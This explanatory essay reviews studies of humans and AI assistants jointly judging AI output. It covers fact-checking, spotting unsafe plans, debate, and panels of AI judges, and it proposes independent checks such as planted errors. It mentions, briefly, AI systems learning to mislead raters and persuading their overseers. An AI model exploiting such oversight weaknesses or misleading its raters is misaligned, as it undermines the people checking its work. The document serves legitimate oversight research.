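AI assistants could help people judge other AI systems. But Shah and colleagues warn that if an assistant gives a rater the answer with a persuasive explanation, she may always defer to it, which would make her involvement pointless.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority verdict of the human raters. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

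The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Only showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong. Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a form of one-round debate, made no clear difference.

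With help from the evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for the AI's confidence using the same sentences. By a later round, practice had apparently helped the same pool of raters more than the assistant had, and unaided individuals were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full report with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

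AI critics, which point out faults in another AI's work, have had a similar limitation. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, which critiques code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks closer to an overseer's work, such as spotting an unsafe plan or deception by an AI. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Without help, committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of all the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore be right 78 per cent of the time.

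AI help seemed to remove much of this advantage. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time unaided, but only 20.6 per cent when they could see Sonnet's three best answers. Results were similar when Gemini split the task into parts and suggested an answer to each. Overall accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points with either kind of help, because people did better on the questions the AI got right. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that the committees were correcting the AI less often.

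This matters most when the AI has missed a danger. Committees correctly judged 89.7 per cent of a set of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent when they saw Sonnet's answers and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. They also tried many ways of predicting whether to trust the people or the AI on each question. On average, even the best of these did slightly worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

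### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel of judges can outvote a member's mistake only if the others don't share it. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, about five people rated each sentence, and individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The majority was right 80.6 per cent of the time, so voting helped, but many people were wrong about the same sentences. Approval training could make this worse, since most of Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate when judging the trained models.

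In the trial by Carro and colleagues, voting seemed to work better than discussion, although the votes were simulated. The researchers took the answers that people gave individually before and after reading a debate, and calculated what groups of them would have decided by vote. With more weight given to confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Some of the same people also discussed the debate for a few minutes after reading it, and their accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent afterwards.

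The researchers also tested panels of AI judges, and instructed some of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 26 per cent of the time and wrong answers 18 per cent of the time. When the panel contained different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up correct answers 19 per cent of the time and wrong answers 26 per cent. The researchers had also given the different models different personal backgrounds, so either kind of variety may have helped. Iterated amplification would use copies of an assistant that imitates one overseer, which is closer to the single-model panels, the less successful kind.

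People and AI systems may be better checks on each other than two AI systems are. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the mistakes of people and those of AI models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. A developer who replaces human judges with a second AI may gain accuracy but lose some of the ability to catch the first AI's mistakes.

### Which judgements need independent checks

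People are most reliable when they can check a specific claim against something the AI did not produce or choose. For example, they can check whether a quotation appears in its source or whether a program passes a test the AI could not predict. People are also the best authority on what they want, and Jain and colleagues argue that they are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. But the GPT-4o case suggests that people should be asked about their preferences again after they have seen the results of taking the AI's advice.

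A judgement that a long or technical answer is correct needs an independent check, especially if developers trained the AI on similar judgements. Developers could give a sample of approved answers to specialists who have plenty of time and whose verdicts never enter training. If raters' approval rises but the specialists find no improvement, the AI may be learning to mislead the raters. The specialists should also work without seeing the AI's explanation, because the participants who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in its mistakes.

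If an overseer records her verdict before she sees the AI's, the record shows what she thought without its influence. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this arrangement, and *EduPanel* (2026) describes a way to do so. Twelve experts scored teaching videos alone and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. An employer could plant errors in the same way to find out how many of an AI's mistakes its overseers catch.

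A judge's confidence is useful but insufficient evidence that a verdict is right. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, people who read debates and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time. Even the 88 per cent accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported leaves about one verdict in eight wrong, so a single judge's approval should not be enough to release a system that could do serious harm. None of these judges controlled an AI system, so the trials don't show how staff who control one would respond if it tried to persuade them.
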